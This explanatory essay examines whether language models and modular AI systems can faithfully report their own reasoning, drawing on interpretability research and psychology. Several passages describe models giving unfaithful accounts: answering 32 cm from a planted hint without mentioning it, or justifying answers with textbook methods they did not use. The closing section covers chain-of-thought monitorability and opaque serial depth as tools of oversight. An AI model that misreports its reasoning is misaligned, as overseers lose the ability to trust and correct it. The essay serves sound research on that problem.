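# Whether modular AI systems can faithfully report their own integrated reasoning

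## What it means for a report of reasoning to be accurate

A large language model can produce text about its own workings as easily as about anything else. If someone asks it for the perimeter of a triangle, it usually gives a few lines of working and then the answer. If they then ask how it got the answer, it writes an explanation. Both the working and the explanation are reports, meaning accounts in words of how a system reached an output. People use these reports to check an answer, find the source of a mistake or decide whether a system is safe to use.

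A report is a sequence of words, but the work behind it may consist of many computations running at once. That work may also pass through several modules, such as an image encoder, an equation solver, or a second model that runs searches. Modules are parts of a system that each have their own function and only a limited channel to the other parts. Judging whether a report describes such work accurately requires knowing how the system produces the report and what counts as accurate.

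### How a model gets from a question to an answer

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every list by arithmetic, partly based on the lists for earlier tokens. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an activation as a vector indicating the state of the computation at one layer. One run through the whole stack, called a forward pass, produces a score for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts the next pass on the longer text, so an answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred passes.

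A language model uses the same number of layers in each pass, however hard the question is. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes a single pass badly suited to procedures whose length depends on the problem, where each step depends on the last and the system has to work out when to stop. The model can get around this limit by writing out partial results, which every later pass can read and build on. The paper cites an idealised analysis in which a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) allowed to write *t* intermediate tokens can reproduce any computation that takes a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) *t* steps.

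It matters a good deal when the model writes its report. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text that the model writes before its answer. The passes that produce the answer take the trace as input, so the trace can be one of the answer's causes. An after-the-fact explanation may be correct, but it played no part in producing the answer, so an error in it leaves the answer unchanged. A trace isn't guaranteed to be accurate either, because later passes may not use a step written in it.

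### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities that earlier work on explaining models had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Suppose engineers add an explanation-writing component to a model and train that component on explanations written by people. The training pushes the component towards text that reads like a human explanation, but doesn't tie that text to what the rest of the model did.

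In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the convincing explanation that comes with it for the model's actual reasoning. A clumsy explanation would have made the judge more cautious.

Readers' ratings of an explanation can't measure its faithfulness. Readers who understood the model well enough to judge that would not have needed the explanation, so they end up rating its plausibility. Comparing the report with an expert's explanation of the correct reasoning also fails, because when the system reasons wrongly, an accurate report has to describe that wrong reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject judging explanations by whether they help people do their jobs. They imagine a system that highlights words in its input as the supposed grounds for its decision. It highlights random nouns and verbs when the decision is correct, and random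 punctuation marks when the decision is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust decisions accompanied by highlighted punctuation, and their performance would improve even though every highlight misrepresented the grounds for the decision.

Researchers still use this distinction and still find faithfulness hard to measure. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because researchers can assess it only through proxies, each with its own assumptions, and the results can vary across tasks and models.

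### Four criteria, tried on a triangle

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness down into four criteria, and they supply a small example on which one can try them out. The question asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical trace notes that the third side is missing, applies Pythagoras's theorem (25 + 144 = 169), takes the square root to get 13, and adds 5, 12 and 13 to reach 30 cm. Now someone plants a false line in the prompt, to the effect that 5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm. A model may go through the same steps, copy the planted total into the last one, and answer 32 cm without a word about where the number came from. (The case is an illustration and not an experiment.)

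*Causal relevance* concerns the individual step. If replacing a step with its negation leaves the answer unchanged, the step was irrelevant and does not belong in the explanation. In the undisturbed trace, an assessor could change the hypotenuse to 14 and let the model continue. An answer of 31 would show that the step affected the answer. With the planted line in the prompt, the model might well answer 32 whether the hypotenuse is written as 13 or 14. In that case the Pythagorean working, though correct, did not affect the answer.

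*Causal dependence* means that the conclusion rests on the written reasoning rather than on something else. To test for it here, the assessor would delete the planted line. If the answer falls back to 30, then the 32 came from the prompt and not from the addition that the last step appears to perform. Causal dependence overlaps heavily with relevance, but a trace can have one without the other. Barez and colleagues describe a model that writes 16 for the hypotenuse, then adds 13 instead in the next line and gets the right perimeter. The 16 had no effect on the answer, so relevance fails. The answer may still depend on the trace, because working out a hypotenuse was a step toward it.

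*Completeness* requires the trace to disclose every factor that was critical to the conclusion. The trace that ends in 32 is incomplete because it omits the planted line. Adding a sentence saying that the prompt gives the total as 32 cm and that the last step uses that figure would fix this. Experiments that plant a hint and then check whether the report mentions it are testing for completeness.

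*Soundness* means that the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as logical correctness or agreement with the law. The trace fails again, because five, twelve and thirteen do not add up to 32. The repaired trace also fails, even though it hides nothing. Barez and colleagues seem inconsistent about whether soundness is required. They write that it is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly, but shortly afterwards they call all four criteria jointly necessary. Their short summary of faithfulness supports the first position, which is the better one. It requires an explanation to identify the causally important factors and describe correctly how they relate to one another, which covers only the first three criteria. Soundness is a property of the reasoning, and someone looking for a fault would want an accurate report of unsound reasoning.

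### What a faithful report may leave out

Barez and colleagues ask that a report of reasoning be a correct causal abstraction of the computation, not a list of every activation, which no readable text could provide. A causal abstraction is a coarse description with a few parts, each of which stands for something in the detailed system. It is correct if changing one of its parts has the same effect as making the matching change in the system.

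An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, which Šekrst and Geld retell, illustrates the idea. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The coarse description of its reasoning is that Dallas leads to Texas, and Texas leads to Austin. If that is right, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer to that state's capital. When the researchers suppressed the internal feature associated with Texas and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". The description correctly predicted the effect of the intervention, even though it leaves out nearly everything that went on in the network.

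A faithful report can leave out details, such as how the network squares 12 in the triangle example, but it must include the causes that made a difference to the answer, such as the planted 32.

Barez and colleagues don't specify how large a difference has to be before it counts. Jacovi and Goldberg would probably say that no such threshold exists. An explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses information, which means the two will differ on some inputs. A critic who looks long enough can always find such an input, and by 2020 many papers had refuted explanation methods this way. Jacovi and Goldberg propose to measure faithfulness by degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering, or trustworthy only for some groups of similar inputs.

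An unfaithful explanation can still be useful, so one can also object that faithfulness is the wrong thing to want. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justifies it with textbook medicine. The doctor can check the textbook argument, which may be all that's needed for this patient. But the report is false about how the model reached the diagnosis, even though the medicine is sound. That begins to matter with the next patient, who may resemble the training cases on the surface and have a different disease. Barez and colleagues worry that such an explanation hides systematic errors that only the model's actual reasoning would reveal.

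### How much research relies on faithful traces

Barez and colleagues measured how often researchers take faithfulness for granted. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, dated from the end of April 2024 to early June 2025, whose abstracts mentioned chains of thought, and had GPT-4o read excerpts from each and sort the papers into five levels. Papers at the lowest level make no claim about interpretability, and those at the second mention it only as rhetoric. The third level, with 15.2% of the papers, covers those that show traces to readers as explanations but build nothing on them. The central claims of papers in the top two levels would fail if the traces were unfaithful. In 18.6% of the papers, a method depends on faithfulness, such as one that diagnoses a model's errors from its trace, and in another 3.1% a safety or deployment argument does. The combined share of 21.7% did not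 decline over the period.

The shares were higher in two fields where mistakes are dangerous, medical AI (14 of 35 papers, or 40%) and autonomous robots (14 of 37, or 38%). In law and finance, the share was 3 of 13 (23%).

The overall figure of 21.7% may be too high. Barez and colleagues classified a random 100 of the papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and agreed with the model to within one level on 80% of them. In ten cases, GPT-4o put a paper in the top two levels and the human annotator did not. GPT-4o should have put about 22 of a random 100 papers in those levels, so the true share could be little more than half of 21.7%, unless GPT-4o also missed papers that belonged there. Most of the disputed papers used traces inside a method, for example as a training signal, without making an explicit claim about interpretability. Papers in the three high-stakes fields went through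 extra automated and manual checks, but there are few of them. Even at half the reported rate, the main result of about one paper in ten would depend on an assumption that may never have been tested.

### What people know about their own reasons

Psychologists encountered the same problem in people decades earlier. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a study in which interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

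They also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other. When they got stuck, Maier walked past and set one cord swinging as if by chance. They typically tied a weight to a cord and made it a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had first seen a weight twirled on a cord, a cue Maier had shown to be useless, and all of them credited that cue.

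Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons often consult a theory of what usually causes what, rather than their memory. Outside observers who had only read a description of an experiment guessed much the same causes as the participants reported. On this view, a person's report is accurate when the true cause happens to be a plausible one. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in their evidence, including that the stocking buyers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that none of the studies shows that people could *never* report correctly. A later critique, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), called their review of earlier research selective and argued that their own data could reflect what participants thought the experimenters expected. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about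 Telling More Than We Can Know*, noted that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies, but that no experimental programme had continued its work.

A case closer to a modular machine comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main connection between the halves of the brain, to treat epilepsy. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998) describes one patient whose left hemisphere, which controls speech, saw a bird's foot while the right hemisphere saw a snow scene. The patient then chose from a set of cards. The right hand picked a chicken, and the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked a shovel. When Gazzaniga's team asked why the left hand was pointing at the shovel, the patient answered at once that one needs a shovel to clean out the chicken shed, though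 the speaking hemisphere had not seen the snow. Gazzaniga calls the mechanism behind such answers the interpreter. The hemisphere that spoke lacked the information on which the other had acted, and the fluent answer did not reveal this.

Later work suggests that the separation is less complete. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reports that patients differ from one another, and that they can detect and locate a flash anywhere in the visual field and report it with either hand or in speech. Most of them fail at recognising and comparing objects across the two halves of the field.

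In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied to the sceptics that a report's accuracy depends partly on when the person gives it. In their model, people thinking aloud voice what is in short-term memory, and such reports tend to be correct. People who are asked later, or asked about information they never attended to, have to infer an answer. Most of the inconsistent reports they found in the literature were retrospective. In one series of card-sorting trials, people stated a rule before placing each card, and the placement matched the rule in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. The studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review, by contrast, mostly asked after a delay, and some asked for things that no memory could contain, such as why a participant had behaved differently from people in another group. Ericsson and Simon also argue that although reports made during a task leave out a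 lot, particularly practised steps that have become automatic, these omissions do not discredit what the reports do contain.

A model writes a reasoning trace as it works, much as a person thinks aloud, whereas an after-the-fact explanation is like an answer to a later question. This similarity in timing gives some reason to expect traces to be more accurate, but the analogy is limited. A person thinking aloud voices what is already in memory, while a model's later passes use the written trace as part of their memory.

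## Finding which part of the system writes the report and what it can see

The system's design determines what a later pass can use besides the written text. An assessor can begin by drawing a diagram of the system, with a box for each part and arrows labeled with what one part passes to another. One box is the reporting module, which writes the report. If no arrow carries a piece of information to that box, the report can include it only by inference or luck.

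In an invented example, a clerk uploads a photograph of an invoice to an AI assistant and asks whether the amount is right. An image encoder turns the photograph into vectors, which a language model reads along with the question. The language model sends a sub-agent to find the supplier's contract, passes some figures to a calculator, and answers that the supplier has charged 340 euros too much. If the clerk asks how the assistant reached that answer, the language model writes the explanation. It has the encoder's vectors, the calculator's result and the sub-agent's closing message. If the sub-agent found two contracts, picked one and didn't mention the other, the language model could still give a sensible explanation of why this was the right contract, but only by guessing.

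Six arrangements cover most of the systems an assessor is likely to meet, often in combination. One is the mixture-of-experts model, a transformer whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them. Another uses an orchestrator, a language model that divides a job among other language models, called sub-agents.

| Arrangement | Reporting module | What reaches it | What usually doesn't |
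|---|---|---|---|
| One transformer | The same network, at later tokens | The text, plus stored vectors from every layer | The top layer's output, apart from the chosen token |
| Mixture-of-experts model | The same network, at later tokens | As above, with the experts' contributions mixed in | The record of which experts handled which token |
| Image or audio encoder with a language model | The language model | Vectors | The encoder's intermediate steps, and any detail it discarded |
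| Language model with a tool or solver | The language model | Text, often only a result | The steps between the call and the result |
| Orchestrator with sub-agents | The orchestrator | Text, often only a closing message | The sub-agents' activations, and most of their traces |
| Separate model that summarises a hidden trace | The summariser | The text of the trace | The first model's activations |

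Where modules exchange only text, a log of their messages is a complete record of what the reporting module received. The assessor can easily check an explanation against this log. If the invoice assistant's explanation includes a detail of the contract search that isn't in the log, the language model inferred it or made it up. Vectors carry more information than text, but people need special tools to read them. An encoder may also shrink a photograph before processing it, and later parts of the system cannot see any small print lost at that stage.

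Several AI companies hide the raw reasoning trace and show users a summary written by another model. The summary may misdescribe the trace, and the trace may misdescribe the computation, so an assessor who has only the summary can't tell which one introduced an error.

### What a transformer can read of its own past

People sometimes assume that a language model starts afresh at every token, with nothing to go on but the text so far. In fact it keeps a good deal more. At each layer, the network computes three vectors for each token, a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to that point, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It then takes the weighted sum of the values. In the simplified notation of *Cache What Lasts* (2025), the result for token *t* is

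$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} \exp(q_t^\top k_j)}\, v_i$$

where *q*, *k* and *v* are the queries, keys and values. The program stores the keys and values so that it needn't compute them again. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes two phases. The program first processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the store at every layer. After that, each new token adds one key and one value per layer, and its query runs against everything in the store.

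The store, known as the key-value cache, holds keys and values computed from the text, not the text itself. As *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers* (2026) points out, the keys and values at a position in a multi-layer network depend on the context in which the network processed that position. So when the clerk asks for an explanation, the language model can draw on internal states from when it worked out the answer. A second model reading the same conversation, such as the summariser, would compute its own keys and values and have no access to the first model's.

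Depth limits this access. Each layer computes its keys and values from its input, before adding its own contribution. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that only higher layers can read what a given layer produced. If a representation of "this total looks too high" first appears at layer 30 of a 40-layer network, only layers 31 to 40 can read it at later tokens. The output of layer 40 never enters the store, because no layer takes it as input.

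Only the chosen token returns to the model's first layer. According to Wang and colleagues, this channel carries at most log₂|V| bits, where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For Mistral-7B, a small open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the limit is about 15 bits. The token replaces a top-layer state of 4,096 numbers. A model that needs a result from its late layers in its early ones must therefore either write it out as tokens or compute it again.

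A network sometimes fails a question because a fact it has computed isn't available to the layers that need it. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) cites an experiment by Biran and colleagues on two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. If the network completes the first step too late, too few layers remain for the second. Feeding the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of these failures. An explanation could fail for the same reason, although the experiment tested answers rather than explanations.

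Within these limits, the access is broad. A result can move up the layers and along the text in any order. *There are two distinct information highways in the transformer architecture* counts C(*m* + *n*, *n*) possible routes up *n* layers and along *m* positions. That is 10 routes for three layers and two positions, and the number grows very quickly as layers and positions are added.

A model might not use any of this when it explains itself. The attention weight on an earlier position can be close to zero, and a model trained to predict text can often write a plausible explanation without looking up the states that led to its answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do look them up. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* describes tests in which some prompts included an explanation of how information flows through the cache.

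The assessor also needs to check that the stored states still exist. Some designs have layers that keep only a fixed window of recent tokens, and engineers have developed ways to cap the size of the cache, which otherwise grows with every token. Some services also delete the reasoning trace from the conversation before the user's next message. If the user then asks how the model reached its answer, the model has neither the words of the trace nor the states that went with them.

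Design changes can widen this access. Wang and colleagues combine the previous top-layer state with the chosen token and feed both into the bottom of the stack, so every layer can draw on the results of the full stack. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens, and these matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. The new models also tended to write shorter reasoning traces, though the evidence for that is preliminary. This is a mixed result for someone who relies on reports, because the passes that write an explanation would have more to draw on, but the model would write down less of its reasoning.

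### Fodor's modules

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human perception and language work through modules, while general thinking doesn't. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) compares a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. The module can use that database and its current input, but not everything the person knows. Fodor's shortest argument uses the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Learning that the lines are equal doesn't change how they look.

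Fodor calls this restriction on what gets into a module "encapsulation", but reports depend more on what gets out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that Fodor also held that central thought has limited access to a module's intermediate results, which makes them unavailable for explicit report. For example, a listener probably builds a series of representations of the sounds, words and grammar of speech, but only the meaning reaches consciousness.

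Critics have mostly challenged encapsulation. The philosopher Jesse Prinz pointed to the McGurk effect, in which people who hear one syllable while watching a mouth form another report hearing a third. Defenders can answer that speech perception is a single module that takes in both sound and sight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds other cases harder to explain this way, such as viewers who report two flashes when one flash comes with two beeps. These cases show extra information getting into perception, but they do little to show that people can report perception's intermediate steps.

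A calculator or equation solver fits Fodor's description closely. It works from what the call contains and returns a result to the language model. An image encoder also fits fairly well. In the common design, it processes the picture without the user's question, so telling the system that the two lines are equal doesn't change the encoder's output. But that output is richer than Fodor had in mind. He thought modules delivered something shallow, on the level of "dog" or "chair", whereas an encoder may pass on hundreds of vectors.

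Sub-agents match Fodor's claim about access but little else in his account of modules. They are slow and general, and they may be as capable as the orchestrator. The architecture of the mind limits access to Fodor's modules more or less permanently, but an engineer can change a setting to make a sub-agent return its whole trace.

The single transformer is the hardest case. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, notes that such a network has no obviously separable input processors, but the study still found something like Fodor's limited access in it. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers estimated how much an activation raises the chance that the model will produce that token, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. This identifies representations that the model is ready to put into words, which were a small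 part of what the network represents. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model could still parse its input and write fluently, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

This suggests that multi-step reasoning relies on the same representations the model can verbalise, which is fairly good news for reports. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may make the reportable part look smaller than it is. Still, a good deal of automatic processing lies outside the reportable part, and the assessor could not have learned that from the boundaries in the diagram.

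### Specialised parts inside one network

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses experts afresh for each token at each expert layer, and their outputs go back into the vector that all later layers share. The experts therefore can't each be asked for an opinion like members of a committee. Their effects can reach later tokens through the key-value cache, but the model doesn't receive a list of the router's choices. An engineer can log those choices, but the model has no such log to draw on when it writes that it "consulted its mathematics expert". There may not even be a mathematics expert, since standard training doesn't assign experts to subjects and engineers adopted the design mainly to save computation.

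Specialisation also arises without being designed. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. Eight tasks tested language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each of these domains with a different network in the human brain.

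For each task, they wrote pairs of problems that differ in one detail and so have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated each neuron's contribution to the correct answer by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two problems by the sensitivity of the model's output to that neuron. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the changed detail and affects the model's answer.

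The researchers compared the top 0.1% of neurons for every pair of tasks. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. A clustering program given only these overlaps largely recovered the four domains. The overlap within a domain is still low in absolute terms, so the groupings are loose.

Because the scores are approximations, Han and colleagues also intervened directly. They replaced the activations of the top neurons for one task with those from the alternative version of the problem, then measured accuracy on another task. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9% if the two tasks shared a domain and by 2.5% if they didn't.

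| Domain of the altered neurons | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The groupings could reflect vocabulary, since social tasks mention feelings and physical ones mention materials. GPT-2, an older and much weaker model, serves as a control for this. It represents the meanings of such words but can't do the reasoning tasks, and it showed only a broad split between language and everything else. The comparison with the brain is less settled. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested many of these tasks on people in a scanner, so the assignment of tasks to brain networks is partly a hypothesis.

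The study found specialisation, which is different from limited access. Of the features on Fodor's list, specialisation comes closest to selective breakdown, where damage to one system leaves the others working. The specialised neurons sit largely in the same middle and late layers and write to the same vectors, so the results don't show that one group is closed off from another. The study also didn't ask the models to explain their answers, so it leaves open whether an explanation of a physics problem draws on the neurons used to solve it.

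When the researchers altered the neurons for physical reasoning, the output contained wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Altering the language neurons introduced grammatical errors but left the reasoning largely intact. A well-written explanation is therefore poor evidence that the part of the system that does the reasoning was working properly.

### Whether modular systems are easier to inspect

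A single network is hard to take apart, so building systems from separate parts is appealing. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) proposes a system with specialist encoders, a shared workspace and a controller that decides which module to call. People could inspect and debug each module's output separately, and the controller's decisions would expose the chain of reasoning.

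The experiment that accompanies the proposal is small, as Luthra says, and doesn't build the proposed system. Luthra trained sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that redescribe an activation as a combination of a few features, on activations from one layer of Mistral-7B. The activations came from 200 prompts, 50 in each of four subject areas. One version used a single autoencoder with 1,024 features for all four subjects, and the other used a separate autoencoder with 256 features for each subject. Within a subject, the average overlap between the features active on different prompts rose from 55.7% with the single autoencoder to 71.1% with the separate ones. But only 6.2% of the top features belonged to a single subject, compared with about 5.0% under random assignment.

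Even the gain in overlap is hard to interpret. A smaller set of features could raise it without any help from modularity, and testing a single autoencoder with 256 features would check this. Luthra trained one and writes that the gain holds at matched capacity, but according to the appendix, the study didn't measure this overlap for that autoencoder. At most, the experiment shows that features become more consistent when someone sorts the prompts by subject beforehand. It didn't test whether people find faults faster in a modular system.

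The case for modular design doesn't depend on this experiment, though. In the invoice example, anyone who opens the sub-agent's log can see that the sub-agent found two contracts and used last year's. Finding the same choice inside a single network would have taken a research project. Modules can also serve as the parts of the causal abstraction that Barez and colleagues ask for. The report would have to name the modules whose outputs decided the answer and describe how the system combined them.

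But the language model has to write that report, and splitting the system into modules doesn't make the report more faithful. It may make it less faithful, because each boundary between modules removes information that a single network might have kept in its cache. Giving the language model the other modules' logs would fill that gap, but it could still write the report without using them, just as it can fail to use its own stored states.

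A log can show that the language model called the calculator, but not that it used the result. The model may have chosen 340 euros before the call and kept that figure. The assessor can test this by changing the number the calculator returns, as with the hypotenuse in the triangle example, and checking whether the model's answer changes. This is easy when the calculator passes its result to the model as text, and much harder when the same arithmetic happens inside a single network.

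## Whether one line of text can describe parallel computation

A single network runs many computations side by side within one pass, with no messages to log, while a report puts one word after another. Barez and colleagues treat this mismatch as a likely cause of unfaithful reports in transformers of every size. Their most direct evidence is a 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues, who found that Llama-2 7B, a small open model, follows several pathways at once when it reasons step by step.

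A written explanation of 24 ÷ 3 might describe long division. Inside the network, several attention heads (the units that fetch information from earlier tokens) may be retrieving the answer as a memorised fact, matching 24 to the eight times table, and dividing, all at the same time. These computations also share space, because a network can pack many features into one vector by giving each its own direction, even if the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Barez and colleagues conclude that a single narrative can capture at most one of the pathways. The model writes a concise, plausible narrative that leaves out other pathways that affected the answer.

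### What a report has to carry

A token of text can carry far less information than a network's internal state. For example, a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂(128,000), or about 17 bits, while a state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. Writing out that one state would take about 3,900 tokens, and a network with 40 layers computes 40 such states for every token it processes. Both bit counts are upper limits. The next token is often easy to guess, so it carries far less than 17 bits, and the network probably doesn't fill its states with useful information either.

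A report has to name the causes of the answer and say how they combined, but it doesn't have to transmit the state, so it can take very little information. Suppose that each of 20 factors may or may not have influenced an answer. There are 2²⁰ possible lists of the factors that did, or about a million, so picking out the right list takes 20 bits, slightly more than one token can carry.

Sentences written one after another can describe computation that happened in parallel. A model could write that it remembered 24 ÷ 3 = 8, and then that it also recognised 24 as a multiple of 8. The order of the sentences doesn't imply that the events happened one after the other. A narrative can therefore describe more than one pathway, contrary to the claim that it captures at most one.

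People have already written short descriptions of parallel computation in transformers. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, summarises a study by Brinkmann and colleagues of a small transformer trained to find paths through trees. The network works backwards, climbing one level per layer, and uses certain tokens as working memory for several branches at once. When this isn't enough, it falls back on looking one step ahead. These two sentences give a fair account of a parallel algorithm, but researchers wrote them, not the network, and the network had only one task.

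The length of a faithful report depends more on how the causes combine than on how many there are. If any one of 20 factors was enough to produce the answer, the report can be one short sentence. If the 20 interact without any pattern, a complete report needs an entry for each of the million or so combinations. At one bit each, these entries would fill about 62,000 tokens. It is unclear where a typical answer from a large model falls between these extremes, since most of the detailed evidence comes from small models and simple tasks.

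The parallel architecture doesn't rule out faithful reports, but it may help explain why models write unfaithful ones. A network that used several pathways may not have access to a record of which ones decided the answer, and it can easily write down a familiar textbook method instead. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanations of addition describe carrying digits, but its circuits add by other means. A correct description would have been barely longer. Superposition is mostly a problem for people trying to read activations from outside, because the network's later layers already use features stored this way.

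### When either of two paths is enough

Redundancy can also mislead the assessor, even when the report is accurate. Suppose the invoice assistant flags an invoice if the total exceeds the contract price or if the invoice number has appeared before. One invoice has both faults. The assessor corrects the total, and the assistant still flags the invoice. The assessor then restores the wrong total and corrects the number instead, with the same result. The assessor could conclude from these two tests that neither fault mattered, but the flag disappears when both are corrected.

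The criterion of causal relevance excludes a step from the explanation if negating it leaves the answer unchanged. When an invoice has two faults and either is enough to flag it, applying the criterion to one fault at a time would exclude both and leave the flag without a cause. A faithful report would list both faults and make clear that either was enough. If the report mentioned only the total, a supplier who relied on it would correct the total, resend the invoice and have it flagged again.

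In other cases the second path is only a backup. Barez and colleagues cite work on the Hydra effect, in which blocking one path through a network causes another to take over. If the second path contributed nothing until the first was blocked, it didn't cause the original answer and the report needn't mention it. But removing the first path leaves the answer unchanged whether the second was a backup or was already contributing. For example, if deleting the line "144 = 12 × 12" from a working of √144 leaves the answer at 12, the model may have also retrieved the root from the start, or it may have recovered the root only once the line was missing. To tell which happened, the assessor has to look at what the second path was doing before the deletion.

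Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, study this problem in circuit discovery, where researchers look for the small part of a network that performs a given task. The paper uses the names of logic gates for the ways several connections can feed one component. In an AND gate, the component needs all the connections; in an OR gate, any one is enough; and in an ADDER gate, each contributes a share.

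In the usual test, researchers run the network on a normal prompt and replace the activation on one connection with the activation from an altered prompt. In restoration, they start from the altered prompt and put back one normal activation at a time.

| How two connections combine | Remove one | Start with neither and restore one |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The effect nearly disappears | Almost nothing happens |
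| OR | Almost nothing changes | The effect returns |
| ADDER | The effect shrinks | Part of the effect returns |

Most circuit discovery methods rely on removal, so they find AND and ADDER connections but miss some or all of the OR connections. Restoration finds the OR connections but misses AND connections. Chen and colleagues run both and compare the results. A connection that only restoration finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate.

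They checked this sorting on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. For each receiving component, they removed one or two connections at random, 30 times, and measured the change in the output. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, while removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. The OR result follows partly from the sorting method, which put a connection in that group only if the removal search had missed it. The sorting also depends on the two searches returning circuits of similar size. If the removal search returns many more connections, some ADDER connections end up in the AND group.

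Trying every combination of components would avoid these problems, but 50 components have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Testing the components in pairs would take only 1,225 runs but would still miss a cause that has two substitutes.

Chen and colleagues also found that OR gates typically join several paths that serve the same function, which makes reporting easier. If three paths all identify the person who received something, a report that the model identified the recipient will be correct whichever path produced the answer. Redundancy makes reporting harder when the paths correspond to different reasons, such as the wrong total and the repeated invoice number.

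### Why long reasoning has to go through the text

A forward pass can run a vast number of computations in parallel, but the layer count limits how many it can run in sequence. Longer chains of dependent steps have to go through the tokens the model writes.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base their case for reading reasoning traces on this limit. They argue that a transformer must use the trace as working memory when a task is hard enough. The trace is then part of the computation, so an assessor who reads it sees some of the intermediate results. They distinguish this need from a model's tendency to think out loud on tasks that don't require it, a tendency that training could remove.

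Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify the limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of basic operations that a system can perform between one human-readable point and the next. Each basic operation takes at most two numbers as input. Adding 1,000 numbers therefore has a depth of only 10, because a system can add them in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. Following 1,000 instructions that each depend on the previous result generally has a depth of at least 1,000. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper bounds from 4,490 for the smallest they analysed to 11,662 for the largest.

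For a standard transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

$$D \approx 17L + L\log_2 S + 4L\log_2 d$$

where *D* is the depth, *L* the number of layers, *S* the number of tokens in the text, and *d* the length of the vector for each token, with both logarithms rounded up to whole numbers. With 40 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this comes to 680 + 680 + 1,920, or 3,280. Doubling the length of the vectors adds only 160, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. A longer trace adds almost nothing, because the count starts again at every readable token. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain of thought above 17,000, and depth in open models has grown slowly over recent years.

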